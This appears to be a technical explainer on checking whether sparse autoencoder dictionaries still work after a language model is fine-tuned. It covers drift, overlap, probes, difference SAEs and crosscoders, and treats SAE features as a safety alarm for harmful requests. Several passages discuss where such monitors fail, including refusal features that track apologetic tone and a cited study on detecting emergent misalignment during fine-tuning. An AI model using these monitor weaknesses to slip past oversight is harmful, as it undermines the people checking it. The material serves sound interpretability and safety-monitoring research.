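The researchers found the cause by comparing each token's error with its norm, which is the length of its activation vector. The frozen SAEs failed on a few tokens with very large norms. In the Mistral chat model, 53% of these were the marker that opens a text and 46% were newlines. Such tokens dominate the average because the error is squared. If a vector is 100 times as long as a typical one and the SAE's reconstruction is off by 10%, the squared error is 100 times the squared length of a typical vector.

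The problem also shows up in L0, which rose from 126 to 170 when the researchers included the outliers. For so few tokens to raise the average by 44, each must have activated roughly 20,000 features. The chat SAE explained 69.4% of the variance with every token included. The old dictionary's misfit was therefore real, but confined to very few positions. The researchers first excluded tokens above a norm threshold, and later removed the problem by training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens from the chat model.

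Skipping only the first token is not always enough. In the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, 71% of the outliers were other tokens near the start of the text. A norm threshold catches these too, but the engineers should still report the score with all tokens included. For example, if the alarm uses features at newlines, a reconstruction failure there could set it off or keep it from going off.

Software also differs in how it calculates explained variance. The usual formula finds the unexplained share by dividing the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean. Some evaluation code has instead calculated this ratio for each token and then averaged the ratios, which gives huge activations less weight. The Mistral figures appear to come from such code. With all tokens included, the base SAE's squared error was nearly 700 times the chat SAE's, but its unexplained variance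 was only about twice as high, which can't happen under the usual formula. Before comparing an old score with a new one, the engineers should check that the same formula produced both.

Under the usual formula, huge activations can also make a poor dictionary look excellent. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of all variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, total unexplained variance is

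$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_{\text{first}}$ is the unexplained share along that direction and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the left-hand term nearly vanishes and the remaining errors are multiplied by a tiny number. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of total variance while leaving 33% of the rest unexplained.

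This can almost completely hide that a dictionary is stale. Suppose $w$ is 0.99 and the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly. If fine-tuning raises the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 20% to 60%, the reported explained variance falls only from 99.8% to 99.4%.

One remedy is to calculate explained variance with the dominant direction removed. Another is to exclude activations whose norm exceeds a threshold. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on a public set of SAEs for Qwen models. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at the layers tested and brought the total and corrected scores close together. Dropping the first position reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

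### An outright failure

The same 2024 study found a case that filtering could not fix. On the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE's explained variance was −1,499%, against 79.1% for a chat SAE. Its L0 was 219 instead of 60. Splicing in the base SAE raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, while the chat SAE raised it by only 0.06. The reverse transfer was worse. Splicing the chat SAE into the base model raised the loss to 98.3, compared with 12.45 when the activations were set to zero.

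The researchers think this happened because chat training had changed this model's weights more than is usual for fine-tuned models. That is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between a few existing models, and nobody varied the size of the weight change while holding everything else fixed. A large weight change is still a warning sign that is easy to check, because engineers can calculate it before running the model.

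The failure did not recur in the next generation. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) spliced a base SAE into both versions of Gemma 2 2B, which raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. The dictionary was hardly worse on the chat model, so in that sense it transferred well. But both increases are large, so a small difference between old and new scores doesn't show that an SAE is good.

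### What a pass leaves open

A dictionary can score well on reconstruction without containing the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

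Reconstruction also depends less on the features' exact directions than one might expect. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while keeping the feature directions close to their random starting points, and explained variance was only about 6% lower than for normal SAEs. A frozen dictionary might therefore reconstruct a new model's activations fairly well even if its directions no longer match the model's concepts.

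Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) went further in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar explained variance and automated interpretability scores, even though a random network cannot have learned what a harmful request is. The random networks' SAE features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, even in late layers, whereas the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens with depth.

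Loss recovered isn't informative for random networks, because they predict text so badly that replacing their activations makes little difference to the loss. Heap and colleagues consider the measure meaningful only for the trained models. They trained a new SAE for each network, so their result doesn't show that a frozen dictionary would pass on a random network. But it does mean that the SAE used as a ceiling can score well even if its features reflect nothing the model learned.

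Choosing SAEs by reconstruction error and L0 can lead to worse performance on a real task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for base models with SAEs for fine-tuned models. The SAEs for the fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and much lower L0 on average, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting AI-generated text. The underlying models also differed, so the dictionaries may not fully explain the difference in detection.

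## Testing which features now fire differently

A dictionary can reconstruct a new model's activations well even when some of its features now respond to different text. To find those features, engineers run the same text through the old and new models, encode both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE, and compare the results feature by feature.

### Measuring a single feature

The simplest measure is the firing rate, which is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Mean activation also takes strength into account: it is the feature's average value over all tokens, zeros included. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, define a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation:

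$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(\text{new}) - \bar{a}_f(\text{old})$$

Both measures can miss a feature that has moved to different text, because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, avoid this by averaging the absolute change at each token:

$$d_f = \text{mean of } |f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}|$$

Suppose the company records its "harmful request" feature once per prompt on two harmful prompts, two medical questions and one question about cooking.

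| | Harmful | Harmful | Medical | Medical | Cooking | Firing rate | Mean activation | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 2.8 | – |
| New model: weaker | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| New model: broader | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 80% | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| New model: moved | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 40% | 2.8 | 5.6 |

In the last row, the feature responds only to medical questions, yet its firing rate and mean activation are the same as before. The mean absolute change detects all three problems but doesn't distinguish between them. If a feature is used as an alarm, engineers should also calculate its firing rate separately for the prompts it should catch and the prompts it should ignore. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds features related to refusal by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused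 with harmless prompts that it answered, leaving out prompts on which the model behaved wrongly.

### Overlap and new labels

Engineers can also compare the whole set of active features at a token. The usual measure is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. If 100 features are active in each model and 40 of them are active in both, 160 are active in at least one, and the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25. A weighted version compares each feature's activation in the two models, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses both versions. If every feature stays active but at half its former strength, the plain overlap is 1 and the weighted overlap is 0.5.

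The overlap between the two models' active features is best calculated token by token and then averaged. Over a large collection of text, most features are active somewhere in both models, so the complete lists of active features would overlap heavily even if features had swapped the tokens they fire on.

None of these numbers shows what a feature now responds to. To find out, engineers collect the texts that activate it most strongly in the new model, along with some that activate it only weakly, and write a fresh label without looking at the old one. The numerical measures are still needed, because a feature that responds to the same texts but more weakly would get the same label as before.

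### How well old dictionaries describe chat models

Galichin and colleagues used several of these measures to argue that fine-tuning mostly uses existing features in new ways. They compared the base and chat versions of six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For each base model, they trained TopK SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network, on 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

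Switching from web text to chat conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so roughly two thirds of the loss came from the text. Because Galichin and colleagues changed the text first, the model's share includes any loss that appears only when both change. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with very little loss from either change. They attribute this to the large amount of conversation in its base models' training data.

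The base SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models and chat text. The chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the base SAEs probably fall even further short of the best possible dictionary.

One explanation for such good transfer is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late layers (medians across the six models). On these tokens they calculated an explained ratio:

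$$\frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

This test is fairly easy to pass. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are a squared distance of 0.2 apart, and the researchers kept only tokens that differed by more than that. An SAE with a squared error of 0.1 would therefore have a ratio below 0.5 on all of them. At a ratio of 0.7, the SAE's error is 70% as large as the difference between the two models, so the dictionary could be missing much of what is specific to the chat model.

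The overlap between the features active in each model on the same tokens, which Galichin and colleagues call the intersection ratio, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, between about 18 and 67 were the same.

### How much overlap noise would leave

Galichin and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence that fine-tuning systematically reassigned features. To support that, the overlap would have to be lower than meaningless changes of the same size would produce, and they give no such baseline. Randomly chosen sets overlap too little to serve as one. Two random sets of 100 features out of 65,536 would share 0.15 features on average, an overlap of less than 0.001.

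A better baseline is the overlap after moving the activations the same distance in directions unrelated to fine-tuning. Some of the 100 active features will have encoder outputs barely larger than those the SAE discards. If noise replaced the 30 with the smallest outputs, 70 would remain and the overlap would be 70/130 = 0.54, slightly above the top of the reported range. An overlap of 0.1 requires replacing 82 of the 100, which near-ties are less likely to explain, so the lowest reported overlaps are better evidence of reassignment than the highest.

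Engineers can measure this baseline directly. For each token, they pick another token at random, take the difference between the two models' activations there, add it to the old model's activation at the original token, and encode the result. The added shift has a realistic size and direction but is unrelated to the text at the original token. A control model trained further on ordinary text gives another baseline.

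### The refusal case

Galichin and colleagues' strongest evidence for reuse concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Following *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they computed the chat model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then ranked the old dictionary's features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They combined the top features' directions, with no negative weights, to match the refusal direction as closely as possible.

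| Features used | Cosine, chosen from chat model | Cosine, chosen from base model | Squared length captured (chat / base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 9% / 1% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 19% / 10% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 26% / 12% |

Only 5 of the 64 features were in both lists. The researchers also report that, in causal tests, the features chosen from the chat model influenced refusal far more than those chosen from the base model.

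A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the best weighted sum of 64 unrelated, nearly perpendicular directions would have a cosine of about 0.17 with the refusal direction. But the squared cosine is 0.26, which leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained.

Some of the remainder may belong to features further down the list, since the cosine was still rising between 32 and 64 features. Some may belong to concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. The SAE's training text could also matter, because Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which base-model SAEs trained on chat-focused text could approximate refusal directions. The result shows that old features carry part of the refusal direction, but fine-tuning may still have added something new.

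Different prompt formats also weaken the comparison between 0.51 and 0.34. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The base model has no template, so it received the instruction in a plain format, and the researchers took its activation at a newline. Some of the difference between the two lists of features may come from the format, and running the chat model on the plain format too would show how much.

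*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that harmful prompts already push base models' activations towards the chat model's refusal direction, and that harmless prompts do not. This supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses the direction, but makes it more puzzling that the two lists share only five features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* disputes that refusal is a single direction. If that is right, even a perfect match with one direction would leave part of refusal unexplained.

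The features may also track the style of a refusal rather than the harm in the request. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a base-model SAE to the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. The refusal direction broke down into features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and producing the usual opening word of a refusal. An alarm built on such features would react to an apologetic tone and could miss a harmful request that the model was about to answer.

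Reusing an old dictionary also has limits outside language models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports that standard fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts the old dictionary had found in CLIP. However, that dictionary reconstructed the new activations too poorly to show whether the model lost the concepts or moved them to other directions.

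### Similar activations, different features

Chopra found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on a reasoning task lowered feature similarity, and that fine-tuning on the study's other three tasks lowered it less. The table shows the similarity between the model before and after fine-tuning. The tool-use run had 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000 each.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
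|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra could be right that the model itself now represents the text differently, because raw cosine similarity is high whenever all activations share a large common part, even if the rest has changed. Suppose 90% of each activation's squared length lies along one fixed direction, and the cosine similarity between the remaining parts before and after training is only 0.6. The overall similarity is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. Engineers can check for this by subtracting the average activation before calculating the cosine.

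The SAE's thresholds could also be exaggerating a small change. In the run on refusing harmful requests, feature similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.762 after the first 400 examples, while the activations still had a similarity of 0.984. The next 1,600 examples lowered feature similarity only to 0.707. The study has no control run to show how much of the early drop any training would cause.

Chopra also concludes that safety training disrupts early layers most, after counting 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The counts differ because the method picks ten features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite conclusion, since features changed much more at layer 22.

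### Following features through training

Du and colleagues tracked features through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. This can show when a feature changed, which comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, collects activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints (copies saved during training), trains one SAE on all these activations, and then freezes it. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint. Because the SAE also learns from the later checkpoints, it can include features that the original model hardly used.

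The researchers tested a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters at 13 checkpoints of RL on mathematics problems. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in any feature's mean activation grew towards the end of the network:

| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Those that weakened were features for units and for the people and objects in the problems. Overlap with the original model's active features fell gradually to 0.716. If this figure is an average over prompts, about 27 of the 32 active features were still the same.

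Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations. The RL reward required the right answer to be inside a particular tag, so they scored accuracy both with and without requiring the tag.

| | Correct and tagged | Correct in any format | Tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
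| Model after RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of RL on this test. (The paper's abstract reports that it recovered about 80% of the gain.) Most of that effect came from formatting, since the model was already getting many answers right without tagging them. Doubling the steering strength from its best value reduced tagged accuracy to zero.

These results cover only part of what the model computes. The researchers measured drift at the last token of each prompt, and the SAE left about 52% of the variance unexplained, so RL could have changed many things in that portion without the change appearing in any feature. The drift values also depend on scale. Elsewhere in the paper, one feature at the last layer tested has a drift of 0.47, so a company can't use a figure such as 0.060 as a general limit.

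In SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues trained an SAE on a model's first checkpoint, then initialized the SAE for each later checkpoint from the previous one. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed only 5 or 15 million.

In SAE-Track a feature keeps its number, but its direction and meaning can change. One feature at first responded to the word "firm" in every sense and ended up responding only to companies. Directions also kept moving after a feature's meaning had settled. A company that updates its SAE in this way can't assume that the feature it once labelled "harmful request" still responds to harmful requests. Fixed-SAE Track avoids this problem, but it needs a new SAE, with new labels, whenever the company wants to include another checkpoint.

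Another option is to use crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly on several checkpoints, with matching features for each. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut used them in *Crosscoding Through Time* to follow how a model learns grammar. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most features begin to form around one particular point in training. Xu and colleagues saw mostly gradual formation. Both findings can hold if features start to form at about the same time and then develop slowly.

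### Drift as a warning of misalignment

If harmful training changed features in a recognisable way, engineers could use drift to decide when a model needs closer testing. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment is when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

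The researchers' monitor measures how far the average activation has moved along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. One baseline instead used the drift of features in a frozen SAE. The researchers fitted both to runs on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets.

| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
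|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Frozen SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The SAE was weak, with 256 features for activations of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers and only a few seconds of training, so the comparison provides little evidence about a good dictionary. The researchers also averaged the activations over 115 prompts before encoding them, which can hide a feature completely. If a feature's encoder output is 4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half, the feature is active on half the prompts, but its encoder output for the average activation is 0.

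In a control experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained copies of four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and other copies on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far along the trait directions as dangerous training did. Yet in all four models, at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. Engineers need to know which features changed, because a large amount of drift is by itself a poor warning sign of misalignment.

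### Setting a threshold for thousands of features

A comparison of every feature will turn up some differences by chance. Suppose the company samples a million tokens of user messages from each of two months, and one feature fires on average once per 10,000 tokens in both, for an expected count of 100 per sample. If the firings are independent, each count has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, and their difference has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1. For a single feature chosen in advance, a difference of at least 28 (1.96 standard deviations) would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

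But the dictionary has 65,536 features. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 3,300 would set one off even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% among all the tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

A chance that small corresponds to 4.95 standard deviations, so the feature would need a difference of about 70 firings (4.95 × 14.1), such as 65 in one month and 135 in the next. If the first count is 100, the second has to reach about 184 rather than 170, because a higher total implies a higher firing rate and so more random variation.

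This makes the test insensitive to modest changes in rare features. To have an even chance of detecting a 20% rise in how often this feature fires, the company would need about 13 million tokens in each sample. It can detect smaller changes by testing fewer features. If it screens the whole dictionary on one body of text and then retests the 200 most suspicious features on fresh text, the threshold for the retest falls to about 52 firings. If it tests only the feature that triggered its alarm, the threshold is 28 firings.

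Running identical text through both models helps even more, because only the tokens where the models disagree matter. Suppose a feature fires 100 times in the old model and 130 times in the new one, with 97 tokens in common. It then fires on 3 tokens only in the old model and on 33 only in the new one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A difference of 30 firings is therefore enough to detect a change, even when testing 65,536 features.

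### Resampling whole documents

All these thresholds assume that firings are independent, which is rarely true of text. A feature for explosives may fire ten times in one conversation and not at all in the next thousand. 100 firings then come from about 10 conversations, and one conversation more or less changes the count by 10. The standard deviation of the count is then 10 × √10, or about 32, instead of 10. Every threshold for comparing two samples rises by the same factor, about 3.2.

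| Features tested | Difference needed, independent firings | Difference needed, ten firings per document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 88 |
| 200 | 52 | 164 |
| 65,536 | 70 | 221 |

With this kind of clustering, a difference of 70 would occur by chance in about 12% of comparisons. If every feature clustered this way, the company would get nearly 8,000 false alarms.

Some features' firings cluster more than others', so engineers should estimate the variation from the text itself. They draw documents at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with. Each document keeps all its tokens and, if both models read the same text, both models' feature values. The engineers recalculate the difference in firings, repeat the process perhaps a thousand times, and use the spread of the results as the standard deviation of the difference. Drawing individual tokens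 instead would break up the clusters of firings and make the difference look far more certain than it is.

What to resample depends on the claim. If conversations from the same user resemble one another, the company should resample users, keeping each user's conversations together. Nghiem and colleagues wanted to know how their monitors would do on new training runs, so they resampled entire runs. This gave a range of 16.9% to 49.1% for the share of dangerous checkpoints that the SAE baseline missed. The range is wide despite the test's 217 dangerous checkpoints because they came from only a few dozen runs.

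Resampling can't make up for a shortage of documents. If a feature fires in only three conversations, the resampled sets repeat those three in different proportions, so the estimated spread will be unreliable. The company then has to collect or write more text in which the feature ought to fire.

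## Testing whether features are still useful and what the dictionary misses

Comparing activations token by token shows which features behave differently in the new model. It doesn't show whether those features still do the job the company needs, or whether the model represents something that no feature captures. Answering those questions requires tests that use labelled examples or a second dictionary.

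### Probes on a few features and on all of them

To test whether the dictionary still separates harmful from harmless prompts, the engineers can train several probes on its features. Gupte and colleagues follow a procedure from SAEBench:

1. Run each labelled text through the model, encode the activations with the SAE, and average each feature over the text's tokens.
2. Rank the features by how much their averages differ between positive and negative training examples.
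3. Train a linear classifier on the top feature, another on the top 2, another on the top 5, and another on all features.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on texts it has not seen.

They used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, a text's language or the topic of a news story, with 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples each. For the company's alarm, the results might look like this:

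| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| New model: information scattered | 68% | 74% | 84% | 95% |
| New model: information lost | 66% | 68% | 71% | 74% |

In the middle row, the features still carry the information, but reading it takes many of them. In the bottom row, even all the features together don't carry enough of it. The model may still represent the difference, and the engineers can check this with a dense probe on the raw activations.

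Step 2 chooses features again for each model, so the top-1 score can stay at 88% even though it now comes from a different feature. The company's alarm would still use the old feature, so the engineers should also test that feature at its old threshold.

The probe on all 16,384 features is a linear classifier that can fit 4,000 training examples almost perfectly, whatever their labels, so a small drop in test accuracy may reflect overfitting. Using the same examples and training settings for both models makes the comparison fairer. Averaging over tokens can also hide a feature that is active on only one token in a prompt, even though a single token is enough to trigger an alarm.

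### Removing selected features

A feature can carry information about a concept and still be a poor tool for removing that concept, because removing the feature also damages other concepts. Gupte and colleagues test for this with two scores. For both, they start with a linear probe for a concept and rank features by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe and how much more active the feature is when the concept is present. They then set the top 2 to 100 features to zero and, as in steering, leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

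Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether removing features can correct a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose that in the probe's training set every harmful prompt is about chemistry and every harmless one is about cooking. The probe will learn a mixture of harm and chemistry, and it will do badly on a balanced test set that also includes harmless chemistry questions and harmful prompts about cooking. The tester removes the features most closely tied to chemistry and calculates

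$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the probe's accuracies at recognising harm before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly to recognise harm. With accuracies of 60%, 78% and 90%, the score is 18/30 = 0.6. If the biased probe is already nearly as good as the direct one, the denominator is tiny and the score swings wildly.

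Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several concepts and one probe for each. The tester removes the features selected for concept $i$ and measures the accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of the probe for concept $j$, whose normal accuracy is $A_j$:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Suppose removing features lowers the probes' accuracies by these numbers of percentage points:

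| Features removed for | Weapons probe | Drugs probe | Fraud probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Drugs | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| Fraud | 2 | 3 | 27 |

The intended probes lose 27 points on average and the others lose 3, so the score is 0.24. If the score drops to zero after an update, either the removals no longer affect any probe or they damage all the probes equally, so the engineers should report the two averages as well as their difference.

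SCR and TPP measure how features affect probes, not the model's output, so a feature that scores well may still be useless for steering. Scores can also fall because the concept has moved into the reconstruction error, which the tester does not change.

### Looking for a concept in the error

To find out whether the dictionary misses a concept, the engineers can train the same kind of probe separately on the raw activation $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the leftover error $x - \hat{x}$.

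| Raw activation | Reconstruction | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 60% | The dictionary captures the concept. |
| 95% | 72% | 91% | The dictionary misses most of it. |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | The dictionary captures it but gets its strength wrong. |
| 58% | 57% | 56% | The probe cannot find the concept in the model. |

The third row is easy to misread because a probe can detect a concept in the SAE's error even when the dictionary has a good feature for it. If the SAE gives that feature a value of 4 instead of 5, for example, a vector of length 1 along the feature's direction stays in the error. The warning is clearer when a probe is less accurate on the reconstruction than on the raw activation, as Google DeepMind's researchers found for harmful intent.

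The same three probes need to be run on the old model too, because the SAE's error may already have contained a lot of information before the model changed. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on broad text often leave a lot of linear structure in their errors.

Some evidence about fine-tuning survives mainly in the SAE's reconstruction error. The 2026 study *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* trained detectors to recognise whether a document was part of a model's fine-tuning data. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors worked less well on the reconstruction but recovered much of the lost signal from the error. Detectors also did better with the error than with the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE from six families of models. Differences in activation size, text length or word counts did not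 explain this. A test with shuffled labels also gave no sign that the detectors could seem to succeed when there was nothing to learn.

A company that switches off features to make a model "forget" a document could therefore leave behind evidence that the model was trained on it. But membership in the training data is a faint property that no one would expect to have its own feature, so we can infer less from this result about stronger concepts such as harm.

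### Training an SAE on the difference between two models

Probes need labelled examples, so they can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. One way to search without labels is to run the same text through both models, subtract the old activation from the new one at each token, and train an SAE on the differences:

$$x_\Delta = x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}$$

Every feature in this SAE then describes a change. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) used the method to argue that base dictionaries miss much of what LoRA adds. He fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions with four sizes of LoRA adapter and trained a difference SAE for each adapter at six layers. He then passed the same differences through the base model's public SAEs. Relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the difference, so a score above 1 is worse than always predicting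 zero. Overlap is the share of base-SAE features active on the difference that were also active on the base model's own activation.

| Layer | Relative error, base SAE | Relative error, difference SAE | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.15–2.46 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 18 | 1.23–1.28 | 0.39–0.41 | 2.0–3.5% |
| 38 | 1.13–1.22 | 0.61–0.65 | 4.1–6.3% |

These figures are weaker evidence for new concepts than they appear, because the comparison puts the base SAE at a disadvantage. It was trained to encode whole activations, not the differences between them. Suppose fine-tuning raises an old feature from 6 to 8, and the feature's threshold is 3. The difference along its direction is only 2, so the base SAE treats the feature as inactive and it adds nothing to the overlap, even though the model is just making more use of an old concept. The decoder also adds a constant bias to every reconstruction.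 That bias suits a full activation but not a small difference, and the differences were smallest at layer 5, where the base SAE did worst. A fairer test would reconstruct both activations with the base SAE and subtract one reconstruction from the other, which cancels the bias.

Prasanth K also compared each difference feature's direction with its closest match among the base features, and the cosine similarity averaged 0.071. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, so the difference features matched the base dictionary hardly better than random directions would. The paper uses a chance level of about 0, but that is the expected similarity for a single random pair. The difference features could be new concepts, or many of them could have learned nothing, since each SAE was trained on only about a million tokens. A second SAE trained on the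 base model would have helped to tell these possibilities apart, but the study had none. The adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so the experiment can't link any of the new directions to behaviour.

A test of behaviour gives better support for difference SAEs. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) fed activations from the base version of Gemma 2 2B into the later layers of the chat version. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's, which is zero when the two are identical. Adding a difference SAE's reconstruction to the base activations reduced this divergence by 88%, while adding only what the SAE had failed to reconstruct reduced it by 30%. The effects need not add up to 100%, because the later layers are not linear. The same test is useful for any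 dictionary of differences, since it measures whether the part left out affects the output.

Some of these features suppress behaviour. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) built a similar hybrid that continued one friendly greeting with the word "concerns" in 42% of samples. Steering with a single difference feature cut this to at most 2%. An engineer who looked only for topics the chat model had started to discuss would miss such a feature.

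### Crosscoders

A difference SAE describes what changed but not what stayed the same. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For models A and B reading the same token, the crosscoder computes one set of feature values from both activations and then reconstructs each activation with its own decoder:

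$$f = \text{ReLU}(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}^A = W^A_{\text{dec}}f + b^A_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W^B_{\text{dec}}f + b^B_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The loss adds both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

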